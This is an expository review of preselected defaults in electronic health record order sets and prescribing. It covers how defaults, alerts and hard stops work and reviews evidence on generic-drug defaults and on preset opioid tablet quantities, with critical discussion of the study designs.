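# Preselected defaults in electronic health record order sets and prescribing

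## What is a preselected default in clinical ordering?

A preselected default is a value or choice that is already in an order form when it opens and takes effect if the clinician changes nothing. Clinicians fill in these forms in an electronic health record (EHR), the software they use to read patients' charts and place orders such as prescriptions, blood tests, scans, referrals and instructions to nurses. The software sends each order directly to the pharmacy, laboratory or department that will carry it out. Forms usually open with part of the order filled in, such as a drug strength, a number of tablets or a row of ticked tests.

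Hospitals care about defaults because one software change reaches every order of that type without requiring clinicians to take a course first. Behavioural scientists class defaults as nudges, which change how options appear but forbid none of them and leave incentives nearly unchanged. Patel (2018), in *Nudge Units*, gives the preset duration of a new opioid prescription as a medical example. Defaults in clinical ordering are also of interest outside medicine because clinicians are trained experts with the authority to refuse, they approve choices proposed by software many times a day, and the software logs what they do.

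### One prescription, field by field

Suppose a clinician wants to prescribe tablets in an outpatient clinic. athenahealth's *Quick Reference — To create an order for a prescription medication* gives the sequence for one American system. She searches for the drug and clicks on a result, which opens an order form. The form has fields for the sig (the directions to the patient for taking the drug), the quantity, and the number of refills, followed by a "dispense as written" box that tells the pharmacy not to substitute another product, and a field for the pharmacy. She can also add a note to the pharmacist and an earliest fill date before she clicks to sign.

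How much of the form is prefilled depends on the system and on who configured it. Western Health's *Medications* (2023) describes a system at an Australian hospital service in which the order type is already set to "Outpatient Prescription" before the clinician searches for a drug. The clinician then picks the drug together with an "order sentence", a ready-made line of details. *Order Details*, Health PEI's training material for physicians on Prince Edward Island in Canada, states that these sentences contain the most common details for an order but do not cover everything. In the Health PEI system, the start time is the moment of ordering unless someone changes it, the priority may already be set to "Routine", and yellow marks the fields the physician must complete. In many hospital systems, choosing a medicine from the drug dictionary brings up an entire proposed order, as *The impact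 of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* describes.

The patient directions on a prescription, called the sig, can also be prewritten. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* recommends that vendors supply complete default directions for the most common drugs, so that prescribers select directions instead of typing them and use free text only for complicated cases.

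Quantity and refills are the template fields that can have the most effect for the fewest keystrokes. NPAIHB's *Medication Quick Orders Script* (2016), a guide to building such templates, shows one for a blood-pressure tablet with 30 days' supply, 30 tablets, 11 refills and collection at the pharmacy window. A clinician who accepts all of these defaults authorises twelve fills, or 360 tablets, which is about a year of treatment. The script advises against presetting the pharmacy. In athenahealth's form, the pharmacy field may already contain the patient's preferred pharmacy, which is also a default but varies by patient.

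Some defaults determine how a prescription is sent without changing its content. In Connect Care, the record system of Alberta's public health service, a prescription prints on paper unless the prescriber changes the order class to "Fax", according to Connect Care's *Medication Orders*. A faxed prescription has an electronic signature tied to the prescriber's username, password and professional registration number.

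Nothing reaches the pharmacy until someone signs the order, so "changes nothing" has to mean "signs the order as it stands". A clinician who leaves the screen without signing has not accepted the default of 30 tablets, because there is no prescription.

### The kinds of default

The first influence on an order is the list of drugs that a search displays. Connect Care has separate tabs for the clinician's favourites, drugs common in the clinician's specialty, and drugs the local facility stocks. According to Connect Care's *Ordering*, the specialty list opens first, but the page on medication orders puts favourites first, so the arrangement may differ between versions or kinds of order. The facility may not stock a drug on the specialty list, which can delay care, according to the manual.

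A search list is not strictly a default, because no drug is ordered unless the clinician selects one. In their review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, Wang and Groene (2020) separate changes to defaults from changes to the range of options shown. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a clinician in a hurry will order the generic if a search shows generic products and hides the brands one click further away.

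A clearer example is an opt-out checkbox, where the pharmacy supplies the generic drug unless the physician ticks a box marked "brand necessary". The physician Scott Halpern and two colleagues recommended this policy in a *New England Journal of Medicine* opinion article that Penn Medicine summarised. Under an opt-out design, an action happens unless the clinician declines it, while under an opt-in design it happens only if the clinician requests it. *QuitSMART Utah*, the protocol for a trial of help for smokers, describes both designs in the health record software. In the opt-in version, the software gives clinic staff the option of advising a smoker to quit and offering a connection to a telephone quitline. In the opt-out version, staff must either do this or decline, generally with one keystroke, before they can move on.

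Numeric defaults are the easiest for researchers to measure. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, define prescribing defaults as configuration settings that prefill certain fields of a new order, such as the number of tablets to dispense. At their medical centre in the Bronx, the old setting for opioid painkillers was typically 30 tablets or blank, depending on the product. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority also describes hospitals that prefill common dosing protocols and the times for giving treatments or drawing blood.

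Ticked boxes in order sets are another kind of preselected default. An order set is a prepared list of orders for one condition or event, such as an admission with pneumonia or the hours before an operation. Connect Care's *Order-Related Clinical Decision Supports* also describes order panels, clusters of 15 orders or fewer that a clinician can use alone or inside a larger set. Any item in a panel can start out selected or unselected.

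Hospitals differ in how much they preselect. In May 2026 Alberta introduced two order sets for adult surgical patients, one for elective and one for emergency procedures, both with preselected orders. Connect Care's *New Adult Surgery Preprocedure Order Sets with Preselected Orders* (2026) gives the reasons as faster ordering, consistent practice and fewer entry errors, with room left for the prescriber's judgement. By contrast, La Rabida Children's Hospital's order sets open with a list of favoured medications, none of them fully preset, so someone has to tick each one and usually edit it. Rishi Agrawal, a paediatrician there, calls fully ticked medications "problematic" in *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*. Even an unticked list has some influence on prescribers. Trinkley, Duran and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Nudges to Design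 Clinical Decision Support Tools*, classify the appearance of a recommended order in an order set as a social norm, a hint about what colleagues do.

The last kind is the pended order, which software or staff prepare in full for a clinician to sign. Western University of Health Sciences' *Getting Started with Epic* describes how support staff handle a refill request in Epic, a major American vendor's record software: they complete the prescription and click "Pend" so that a provider can sign it later. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* describes a version called "pend and send", in which the research team prepares a referral for genetic counselling and the clinician signs it from the inbox without opening the patient's visit. Some prescribing software, including the one covered in Atlas.md's *Rcopia Quick Start*, lets users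 sign pending prescriptions in bulk. Orders drafted by AI tools are also pended orders.

A pended order is formally opt-in, since nothing happens if the clinician ignores it. Connect Care deletes saved inpatient orders after 72 hours, or after 36 if nobody has marked them ready for review. But somebody else has already chosen the drug, dose and quantity, and agreeing takes one click. It matters a lot whether other staff can start working from the order before it is signed. Alberta's clinics apply a "second sign" rule to most orders that clerical staff enter, which means other staff can't see the order and nobody can act on it until a prescriber signs. Orders awaiting a "co-sign" are visible to other staff immediately, so staff can begin planning around them.

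### Active choice

The alternative to all of these is active choice, a design with no default, in which the clinician must enter or pick a value. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a doctor who can either suggest a default treatment to a cancer patient or lay out the options neutrally and ask her to choose. He notes that active choosing clearly appeals to people who reject paternalism. An EHR designer must likewise decide whether to suggest a default to the doctor or require the doctor to choose.

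A blank field ensures an active choice only if the software prevents the clinician from proceeding until it is filled, as with the yellow fields on Prince Edward Island. athenahealth's prescription form has a smaller example. If the prescriber changes the unit, say from bottles to tablets, the form clears the quantity and she must enter a new one. The company describes this as a deliberate safety feature; without it, an order for one bottle could become an order for one tablet.

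Wang and Groene classify active choice as a type of change to defaults, which can confuse readers. One active choice design they list prompts the physician to "accept" or "cancel" an order for a colonoscopy or a mammogram. This is an active choice because the physician must answer, but the software has already picked the test, and the screen looks much like a pended order.

Halpern and his colleagues favour the generic drug as the default, but they argue that physicians should actively select each dose, because a system that defaults to the lowest or most popular dose invites under- and overdosing. This implies that systems should preset the answer when it is the same for nearly everyone and leave the field open when it depends on the patient, which seems sensible. However, theirs was an opinion piece, and people will disagree about how to classify many orders.

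### Where the values come from

The defaults in a hospital's system come from several sources. The vendor supplies the form and its initial settings. A commercial drug database supplies standard units, which can change what the prescriber entered. For example, athenahealth's software may convert "1 bottle of 150" into "150 tablets" to match the database First Databank, and it shows the converted figure beside the original. Local administrators build templates like the one with 11 refills. Groups of clinicians often write the order sets. In Manitoba, Shared Health's *Provincial Order Set Guidelines* cover clinical programs that write sets for use across several health organisations. Alberta keeps one list of preferred drugs per specialty for the whole province.

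Clinicians also create their own defaults. In the Rcopia software, a saved favourite stores the dose, directions, quantity and refills, and recreates the prescription in two clicks. *Epic Tips Feb 2022* (2022), from Albert Einstein College of Medicine, suggests saving the same antibiotic several times under different names. A favourite's name can differ from its contents, as in the document's own illustration, where the entry named "Cipro Sinus 5 days" contains a ten-day course. In Connect Care, a clinician can save a personal version of an order set with different boxes ticked, but can't add or remove items, and loses those settings whenever the organisation changes the original.

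So many people are involved that a default can easily take a value nobody deliberately chose. Halpern's group and Patel both complain that health care sets its defaults haphazardly. Who reviews them afterwards is a separate question.

### Alerts, overrides and hard stops

Defaults are a form of clinical decision support, software that offers recommendations, warnings or reminders during care. The most familiar form is the alert, a warning or reminder that appears in response to an order or to patient data. An alert works only if the clinician notices it and changes their mind, whereas a default takes effect when the clinician pays no attention to it. As a rule of thumb for designers rather than a measurement, Trinkley and colleagues use a scale of expected strength with defaults at the top, at 5, and attention-getting devices such as pop-ups at 2.

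Overriding an alert means going ahead with the order, or dismissing the message, despite the warning. In the system that Commure's *Enter orders* documents, a prescriber can override a dosing alert just by closing the screen and signing the unchanged order. An override can be the right decision, because the clinician may have information that the software lacks. Researchers call an override appropriate when expert reviewers later agree with it.

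A hard stop is an alert that blocks the order until a condition is met. A soft stop lets the clinician continue, sometimes after typing a reason. One surgical resident in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* believed that a stop blocks any opioid prescription longer than three to five days until someone checks the state's database of controlled prescriptions.

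Definitions of "hard stop" vary. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that prevent the action or require a third party to lift the block. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that requires a response before the prescriber can continue. Counts based on this looser definition include many alerts that the stricter one would exclude.

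An alert can also contain preselected orders. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a pop-up for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the chart, with preselected orders for a drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept, defer until the next visit, or override with a reason. Samal, Chen and colleagues call this a hard stop, though a doctor could get past it without anyone else's permission. Accepting only moved the orders to a shopping cart, where the doctor could still sign, pend or cancel them. Accepting the alert and ordering the drug are therefore separate events, and a study can count either.

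### Three ways to study a default

The simplest study compares orders before and after a hospital changes a default. Without a control group, this comparison can show how much prescribing changed, but it is weak evidence that the default caused the change. Bachhuber and colleagues point out that opioid prescribing was also changing under new policies and regulations. If a state limits opioid prescriptions in the same month that a hospital lowers its default, the study cannot separate the two effects.

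A difference-in-differences study adds a comparison group that kept the old default. The estimate is

(new-default group after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

Suppose the average prescription falls from 30 tablets to 20 in clinics with the new default, and from 30 to 25 in clinics without it. The first group fell by 10 and the second by 5, so the estimated effect of the default is a reduction of 5 tablets. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, but not whether something else, such as a new department head, affected only one group afterwards.

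In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new default, so another cause is unlikely to coincide with it. The units may be patients, clinicians or entire sites. The trial behind Samal's alert randomised primary care doctors. Bachhuber and colleagues ran a cluster randomised trial, in which they randomised 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in matched pairs. They randomised by site partly so that colleagues could reinforce one another's habits, and partly to avoid contamination, where people in the control group pick up the new practice. Even so, 26 of the 490 prescribers wrote opioid prescriptions at both intervention and control sites. Because chance could leave the two groups unequal with only 36 sites, they also analysed the trial with difference-in-differences.

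Several earlier studies of opioid defaults tested a new default tablet quantity together with other measures. Even if researchers randomise such a package as a whole, they can't tell how much of its effect came from the default.

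## How far do default drug choices move prescribing?

Changing the default drug has shifted prescribing by as little as 5 percentage points and by more than 50, depending on how the default works and how often clinicians already chose that drug. Most of the evidence concerns the choice between a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent, which has the same active ingredient and is cheaper. Hospitals like to use defaults for this choice because the generic is right for nearly every patient and the savings are large. AAM's *Generic Drug Access & Savings Report* (2018), from the trade association of American generic manufacturers, puts the average copayment at $40.30 for a brand-name drug and $6.06 for a generic. Brand-name drugs made up 10% of prescriptions and 77% of drug spending.

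### Early evidence from one hospital

The early evidence comes from an urban academic medical centre where doctors entered all orders for adult inpatients by computer. *Effects of Computerized Physician Order Entry on Prescribing Practices* (Teich et al., 2000) tracked prescribing there as the system began to recommend particular drugs, doses and frequencies.

The hospital preferred nizatidine among the histamine-2 blockers, which reduce stomach acid. Nizatidine's share of orders for these drugs rose from 15.6% to 81.3% after the computer began displaying a guideline recommending it. For ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, the share of orders with the approved frequency rose from 6% to 75%. The use of heparin injections to prevent blood clots in patients on bed rest rose from 24% to 47% when the computer suggested them. Dose menus reduced the standard deviation of doses by 11%, and the share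 of doses above the recommended maximum fell from 2.1% before computer ordering to 0.6% afterwards. All these changes persisted one and two years later.

These changes are large, but it is hard to say how much defaults contributed to them. The system displayed guidelines, offered alternatives and suggested doses, and a suggestion that the doctor has to accept is closer to an alert than to a default. The study also covered only one hospital and had no comparison group, so the 81.3% includes the effect of anything else the hospital did to promote nizatidine. The heparin figure changed least of the three, perhaps because following that suggestion adds a treatment, while accepting nizatidine only swaps one acid reducer for another.

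### Showing only generics in the search

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, later tried two defaults that did nothing except favour generics. The first changed the search screen. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014), a study led by the physician Mitesh Patel, compared two general internal medicine clinics that got the new screen in January 2012 with two family medicine clinics that kept the old one.

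On the old screen, a search for a brand-name drug listed brand products followed by their generic equivalents. The new screen listed only the generics, and a doctor who wanted the brand had to click another tab. The study ran from June 2011 to September 2012 and covered 255 doctors, 200 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The researchers reviewed more than 20,000 prescriptions, according to Relias Media's *Making Generics “Default” on EHR Increases Prescriptions Over Brand Names*. They counted prescriptions for beta-blockers (for high blood pressure and heart disease), statins (to lower cholesterol) and proton-pump inhibitors (to reduce stomach acid).

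Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the internal medicine clinics than in the family medicine clinics (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.7). The difference was 10.5 points for beta-blockers and 4.0 for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors it was 2.1 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 8.0, which is consistent with either no effect or an effect larger than the average. Attending (fully qualified) physicians responded much as the whole group did, but the estimates for residents were too imprecise to tell whether they did too.

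Wang and Groene rate the quality of this study as strong. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, but they differed in specialty and starting point. Generic prescribing rates before the change ranged from 80.8% to 85.5% in family medicine and from 75.4% to 79.6% in internal medicine. Family medicine was closer to 100% and had less room to rise, so if generic prescribing was growing everywhere, the 5.4-point estimate may be slightly too high.

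Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect is modest. Brands made up between a fifth and a quarter of the internal medicine doctors' prescriptions in these classes, and the new screen shifted roughly a quarter of those to generics.

Changing a list can have a much larger effect than this. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, clinicians could prescribe intravenous fluids from a template that included starch. In April 2009 the hospital removed starch from the template but left it available elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, found that the average volume of starch per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml. The data cover four years from November 2008, so they compare about five months before the change with more than three years after it. Opinion about starch could also have changed during those later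 years, and clinicians there already intended to use less of it. It probably also matters that a Penn doctor who typed a brand name had a product in mind, whereas a Bristol clinician who opened the template may only have wanted a fluid.

### A box to tick for the brand

In November 2014 Penn Medicine introduced its second default, this time in every specialty. The prescription screen had a checkbox labelled "dispense as written", and the system prescribed the generic equivalent unless the doctor ticked it. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) evaluated this default in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*.

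Healio's *Changing default options in EHR increases generic prescribing rates* (2016) reports that the generic share of prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%, an increase of 23.1 percentage points out of a possible 24.7. The study covered new outpatient prescriptions from January 2014 to June 2015 for oral drugs commonly used in ten conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and bacterial infection, and excluded drugs with no generic.

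The comparison with the earlier 5.4 points isn't exact, because the 5.4 is net of a comparison group and covers three drug classes, while the 23.1 is a raw change across ten conditions. The gap is still far too wide for those differences to explain. Patel and colleagues set the two designs side by side to make the point that defaults are not a one-size-fits-all intervention. (The two are easy to mix up. Penn Medicine's *Default Options to Increase Generic Prescribing Rates*, a project page, credits the rise to 98% to the earlier pilot with the search screen, which the published results contradict.)

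Effort can't be the main reason for the gap, since a doctor who wanted the brand needed about one extra click under either design. The designs differed in what happened when a doctor prescribed as usual. Suppose a doctor types "Lipitor", the brand name of the statin atorvastatin. The 2012 screen doesn't initially show Lipitor, so she can either accept atorvastatin or click on the tab, pick Lipitor and sign, in which case the pharmacy receives an order for Lipitor. With the 2014 checkbox, she can pick Lipitor and sign as she always has, and the pharmacy receives an order for atorvastatin.

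The checkbox also covered more orders, because a box on the prescription screen applies however the doctor got there, whereas a change to the search list affects only orders that start with a search.

### Choice, or absence of objection?

The 98.4% therefore includes every order in which the doctor did not insist on a brand, whether she typed the brand or generic name. Finding out how many of those doctors picked the generic requires a record of what they selected before the software replaced it.

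In November 2009, Weill Cornell Medical College in New York reprogrammed its outpatient electronic health record so that when a clinician selected a brand-name drug, the generic replaced it, with the brand name still visible in parentheses. Clinicians could restore the brand with one more click, on "dispense as written". *Promoting Generic Medication prescribing by Order Interface Redesign* (Malhotra, Ancker and colleagues, 2012) compared the year before the change with the year after for 886 clinicians, who wrote close to a million new prescriptions over the two years. The study excluded renewals because they went through a separate part of the software that the redesign did not change.

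Generics rose from 28.2% to 65.2% of all new prescriptions. The total includes drugs that have no generic, which lowers both figures. In the second year, the software replaced a brand the clinician had selected with a generic in about a third of all prescriptions. Clinicians picked the remaining generics themselves, and these made up about 32% of prescriptions, compared with 28.2% the year before. The software's substitution therefore accounts for about 33 points of the 37-point rise, and a change in what clinicians picked accounts for about 4. The new search results also listed generics alongside the brand, which may explain the 4 points.

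In the same records, clinicians kept the brand in 2.1% of all prescriptions, or about 6% of the times they had selected a brand that has a generic.

This calculation can also be done, more roughly, for Penn and for a later paper from the New York group. That paper, *Effects of an e-Prescribing interface redesign on rates of generic drug prescribing* (Malhotra, Cheriff and colleagues, 2016), appears to describe the same redesign but counts only drugs with a generic equivalent. By that count, the generic share rose from 39.7% to 95.9%. The second and third rows of the table are based on the assumption that clinicians kept selecting brands as often as before the change.

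| Data | Brand selected | Brand kept | Share of brand selections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, recorded selections, all new prescriptions | about 35% | 2.1% | about 6% |
| New York, drugs with a generic equivalent | 60.3% | 4.1% | about 7% |
| Penn, drugs for ten conditions | 24.7% | 1.6% | about 6% |

The New York clinicians had been ordering brands more than twice as often as the Penn doctors, yet both groups insisted on the brand about one time in fifteen. This suggests that the final rate of 96% or 98% depends mostly on how rarely clinicians tick the box to insist on the brand, and is a poor guide to what they would have picked without the default.

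A clinician who lets the substitution stand may prefer the generic, may not care, or may not have noticed. Malhotra and colleagues point out that generic names are hard to recall, while companies design and market brand names to be memorable. Many doctors may therefore type a brand name as shorthand for the drug and be happy to prescribe the generic anyway. This explanation is plausible for most of these prescriptions, but nobody asked the clinicians, so the 98% is not evidence that a default persuades doctors to prefer generics.

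### Where clinicians refused

Doctors at Penn rejected the generic default unusually often for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose best-known brand is Synthroid. They chose Synthroid 22% of the time, according to Penn Medicine's press release, compared with about 2% for the brand versions of most drugs. It is unclear from the release whether the 22% refers to all levothyroxine prescriptions or only to those that began as Synthroid. The paper has a more precise comparison, in which the generic share rose by 15.6 percentage points less for levothyroxine than for drugs that had started at a similar rate (confidence interval 14.8 to 16.4).

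In New York, the generic share rose above 90% after the redesign in all but four classes: endocrine, neuromuscular, nutritional and miscellaneous drugs. The endocrine exception fits the Penn result, since thyroid hormones are endocrine drugs. A strong habit of ordering brands did not by itself lead clinicians to reject the default. Before the redesign, they chose generics for only 8.6% of genitourinary prescriptions, and that class still ended above 90%.

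Doctors can keep a patient on a single levothyroxine product by prescribing it by brand name. The American Thyroid Association's guidelines recommend against switching patients between products from different manufacturers, but a pharmacy can switch one generic for another without telling the doctor or the patient. Juan Brito and his colleagues, whose work is covered in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study*, suspect that the guideline therefore encouraged brand prescribing, particularly among specialists. Endocrinologists wrote 40% of their levothyroxine prescriptions for a brand, compared with 15% for primary care practitioners.

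Patel's group concluded that strongly held preferences "appropriately" weaken the effect of a default. The evidence supports the claim that defaults have less effect where doctors have an opinion, and it shows that at least the doctors who prescribe thyroid hormone knew how to override the default. Their opinion may be wrong, though, since the article on Brito's work reports evidence that switching between generic versions is fine.

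Malhotra's group raised the opposite worry, that clinicians might refuse substitution too rarely. They advised caution with automatic substitution, and possibly exempting drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which a small difference in the amount absorbed can make a dose too weak or toxic. If a doctor overlooked the box and left it unticked for one of these drugs, it could affect the patient.

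### How much does the missing control group matter?

Neither checkbox study had a group of clinicians who kept the old form, so newly available generics or pressure from insurers could have contributed to the rise.

The lack of a control group is a smaller problem than usual for the Penn and New York results, because both groups of researchers saw an abrupt rise, and gradual causes would have produced a gradual one. The link between the default and the outcome is also partly mechanical. If a quarter of orders name a brand and the software converts every one with an unticked box, the generic share must jump unless doctors start ticking the box in large numbers. A control group would have helped to measure the effect more precisely, but it is hard to see how other causes could account for most of the 23-point rise.

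In November 2022, a health system changed the default length of statin prescriptions to 90 days. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports that the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, an increase of 21.0 percentage points. Adjusting for levothyroxine prescriptions, which served as the comparison, reduced the estimate only slightly, to 20.3 points (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 22.2).

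This default changed the length of the prescription but not the choice of drug. Before the new default, Black and Hispanic patients, patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and patients from poorer areas were less likely to receive a 90-day supply. Afterwards those differences disappeared, except that Hispanic patients remained 6.9 percentage points behind non-Hispanic white patients, down from 19.9. The share of patients whose statin or strength changed within the 90 days, which could waste part of a longer supply, was about the same before the new default (2.8%) and after it (2.6%).

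*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review of hospital studies, covers nine changes to defaults for drugs, fluids, tests and other care. All nine moved ordering in the intended direction, although the reviewers judged several of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. In one study, a hospital made a platelet count the default after a blood transfusion. Orders for the count rose from 7% of patients to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% after the hospital reversed the default. The fall after the reversal is strong evidence that the default caused the increase, even without a control group.

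### How long the effect lasts

The effects on drug choice have lasted as long as anyone has followed them. Penn Medicine found that its increase in generic prescribing had held two and a half years after the change. The New York group also describes its increase as sustained.

Doctors forget a training course, but the checkbox is on the screen for every prescription, so the rate stays up as long as few people tick it. When the default for platelet orders was removed, ordering returned almost exactly to its old level, so the months with the default had left no lasting habit. Nobody has reported the equivalent experiment with the generic checkbox. The New York clinicians changed what they selected so little that most of the gain there would probably disappear if the software were removed.

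### From the prescription to the pharmacy

All the generic-drug studies count what the doctor ordered, which may differ from what the patient took home. American pharmacists often replace a brand with its generic before dispensing, and Healio quotes the Penn researchers as warning that their intervention may therefore be less effective than it appears. According to AAM, US patients in 2017 received the generic 97% of the time when both versions existed.

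That is close to the rate in Penn doctors' orders after the checkbox was added. Before the change, about a quarter of their orders named a brand, but probably far fewer than a quarter of patients received one. In many cases, the checkbox probably led doctors to order the same generic that the pharmacist would otherwise have substituted. The share of patients receiving generics may have risen by a few percentage points, though a national figure for all drugs is only a rough guide to what Philadelphia's pharmacies were doing in 2014.

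Penn estimates that generic defaults saved more than $32 million in two and a half years. That estimate is too high if Penn counted every order switched to a generic as a brand-name purchase avoided, because pharmacists would have switched many of those orders anyway.

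## How much do preset tablet quantities change opioid prescriptions?

Lowering the preset number of opioid tablets leads many clinicians to prescribe exactly the new number, but it reduces the average prescription by only about two tablets. Unlike the choice between a generic and a brand-name drug, a tablet quantity can take any value, so a new default can lower some prescriptions and raise others, and the average may change little.

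Hospitals have tried preset tablet quantities mainly with opioid painkillers, partly because many patients don't finish their tablets and keep the rest. Bachhuber and colleagues count ten earlier studies in which prescriptions shrank after a hospital introduced or lowered a default quantity, alone or together with other measures. Most of this evidence comes from comparing prescriptions before and after a change, at a time when American clinicians were prescribing fewer opioids anyway.

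### Ten tablets instead of an empty field

In 2015 two emergency departments at the University of Pennsylvania replaced a home-made record system, in which clinicians typed the number of tablets, with one that suggested a number. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) covers 3,264 prescriptions for the departments' most common opioid, a combination of oxycodone and acetaminophen (paracetamol). The new system's search list showed 10 tablets first and 20 second. Clinicians could edit either quantity or click "Database Lookup", where the preset quantity was 28.

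The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% after the departments switched to a record system with a default of 10. Because the departments switched at different times, the researchers could also compare the first department's first four weeks on the new system with the second department, which still used the old one. That comparison showed an increase of 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.4 to 37.5). A new record system changes many things besides the default, but the other changes seem unlikely to have led prescribers to choose exactly 10 tablets.

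However, the mean number of tablets did not change detectably, and the medians fell only slightly, from 11.3 to 10 in one department and from 12.6 to 10.9 in the other. A research brief on the study (LDI, 2018) and a library summary of that brief give the shares that explain why.

| Tablets prescribed | No default | Default of 10 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 20.4% | 15.4% | −5.0 |
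| 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% | +22.7 |
| 11 to 19 | 33.5% | 20.1% | −13.4 |
| 20 | 22.8% | 16.1% | −6.7 |
| More than 20 | 2.8% | 5.1% | +2.3 |

Most of the additional 10-tablet prescriptions came from larger quantities, but some came from smaller ones. Some clinicians who would once have typed six or eight tablets probably now accepted 10, although these figures don't trace individual prescriptions. Delgado and colleagues describe this as a potential unintended consequence and advise hospitals to start with a default set at the lowest quantity that clinicians already prescribe. Prescriptions for more than 20 tablets also became more common. Half of them were for 28 tablets, the second default in the lookup screen, compared with only 4% before the change.

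A rough calculation shows how more than a fifth of prescriptions can move to 10 tablets while the mean barely changes. Suppose that prescriptions below 10 averaged 7 tablets, those between 11 and 19 averaged 14, and those above 20 averaged 28. Prescriptions reduced to 10 then lowered the mean across the two departments by about 1.2 tablets. Those raised from 7 to 10 added back 0.15, and the few additional prescriptions for 28 added back another 0.4, a third of the reduction. The mean falls by a little over half a tablet, from about 13.5 to 12.9, which ordinary week-to-week variation could easily hide.

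How much a default increases prescriptions for the preset quantity also varies between places. In the pilot study *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*, two organisations set a default of 15 tablets for new prescriptions of schedule II opioids, the American legal category that covers stronger drugs such as oxycodone. At West Virginia University, the share of prescriptions for 15 tablets rose from 15.9% to 37.2%. At the other site it rose from 4.1% to 7.2%, which may be due to chance. Clinicians there had rarely prescribed 15 tablets before, so the default may have been far from what they thought their patients needed.

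### Lowering a default that was already there

Surgeons often started from much higher quantities than Penn's emergency doctors, who were already prescribing few tablets before a default was set. Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied surgical patients at three hospitals that lowered the default from 30 tablets to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 tablets to 20 and the average fell by 5.22, according to the summary in Slovis, Riggio and colleagues (2021), *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain Through Default Prescription*. At least half of the prescriptions were still for 20 tablets or more, so many surgeons moved away from 30 without going down to 12.

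Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* covers a further cut in the default, from 12 tablets to 8, which a group of seven hospitals made in January 2023. Across 10,709 operations, the average prescription fell from 101.2 to 96.2 morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that puts opioids of different strengths on one scale. The four-tablet cut in the default therefore lowered the average by less than one tablet, from 13.5 to 12.8 tablets of oxycodone at the common 5 mg strength.

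Slovis and colleagues studied the widest change, which applied to every outpatient opioid prescription at a Philadelphia hospital system and its clinics. They excluded the emergency department, which had changed its settings earlier, and tried to exclude patients with chronic pain. Across 78,246 prescriptions, the median quantity fell from 54 tablets to 42, and the median duration fell from 10.5 days to 7.5. The share of prescriptions above 90 MME a day, a dose doctors should avoid under American guidelines, fell from 27.5% to 22.9%.

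It is hard to attribute much of this to the default. In August 2018 the hospital set the quantity to 10 tablets, but on the same day it made the duration field compulsory and replaced the other duration buttons with a single one for three days. Afterwards three-quarters of prescriptions were still for 18 tablets or more, so fewer than a quarter can have followed the default. Ten tablets was probably unsuitable for many of the patients anyway. The typical morphine prescription lasted 30 days both before and after the change, which suggests that the filter missed a fair number of people with long-term pain.

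The paper also multiplies the 12-tablet fall in the median by about 3,300 prescriptions a month to get 39,600 fewer tablets a month. This calculation is invalid because the total depends on the mean, which the paper does not give.

In most earlier studies, hospitals changed the default without telling anyone, sometimes because the researchers feared that clinicians would override the change if they knew about it. An emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco, announced its change in two emails and at two staff meetings before lowering the default from 20 tablets to 12 in March 2021. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, found that the average fell from 14.01 tablets to 12.00 (confidence interval for the fall 1.44 to 2.58). The average fell for physicians, nurse practitioners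 and physician assistants, but least for physicians.

A default still works when people know about it. It is unclear whether the announcement added to the effect, because no department made the same change without announcing it. Clinicians can prescribe fewer tablets than the default. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the new default was 12, and physicians went from an average of 12.17 tablets to 10.95. The starting average of 14 could therefore have fallen by more than two tablets, although they argue that two was the most they could expect.

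### How much would have happened anyway?

Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, accounted for the falling trend by using an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to prescribing before a change, extends the line past the change, and measures how far later prescribing differs from it. The change was a default of 12 tablets, four a day for three days, for new prescriptions of short-acting opioids at Weill Cornell's faculty practice in New York and later at a network of 31 community clinics.

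In the paper's headline figures, the share of prescriptions at Weill Cornell for 12 tablets or fewer rose 19 points, from 12% to 31%. That share had already been rising since a national guideline came out in March 2016, and in the time-series analysis the default accounted for an increase of 11 points (confidence interval 8.5 to 13.9). The model's coefficients imply a share of about 19% just before the default was introduced and 30% just after. Surgeons and other doctors responded almost identically.

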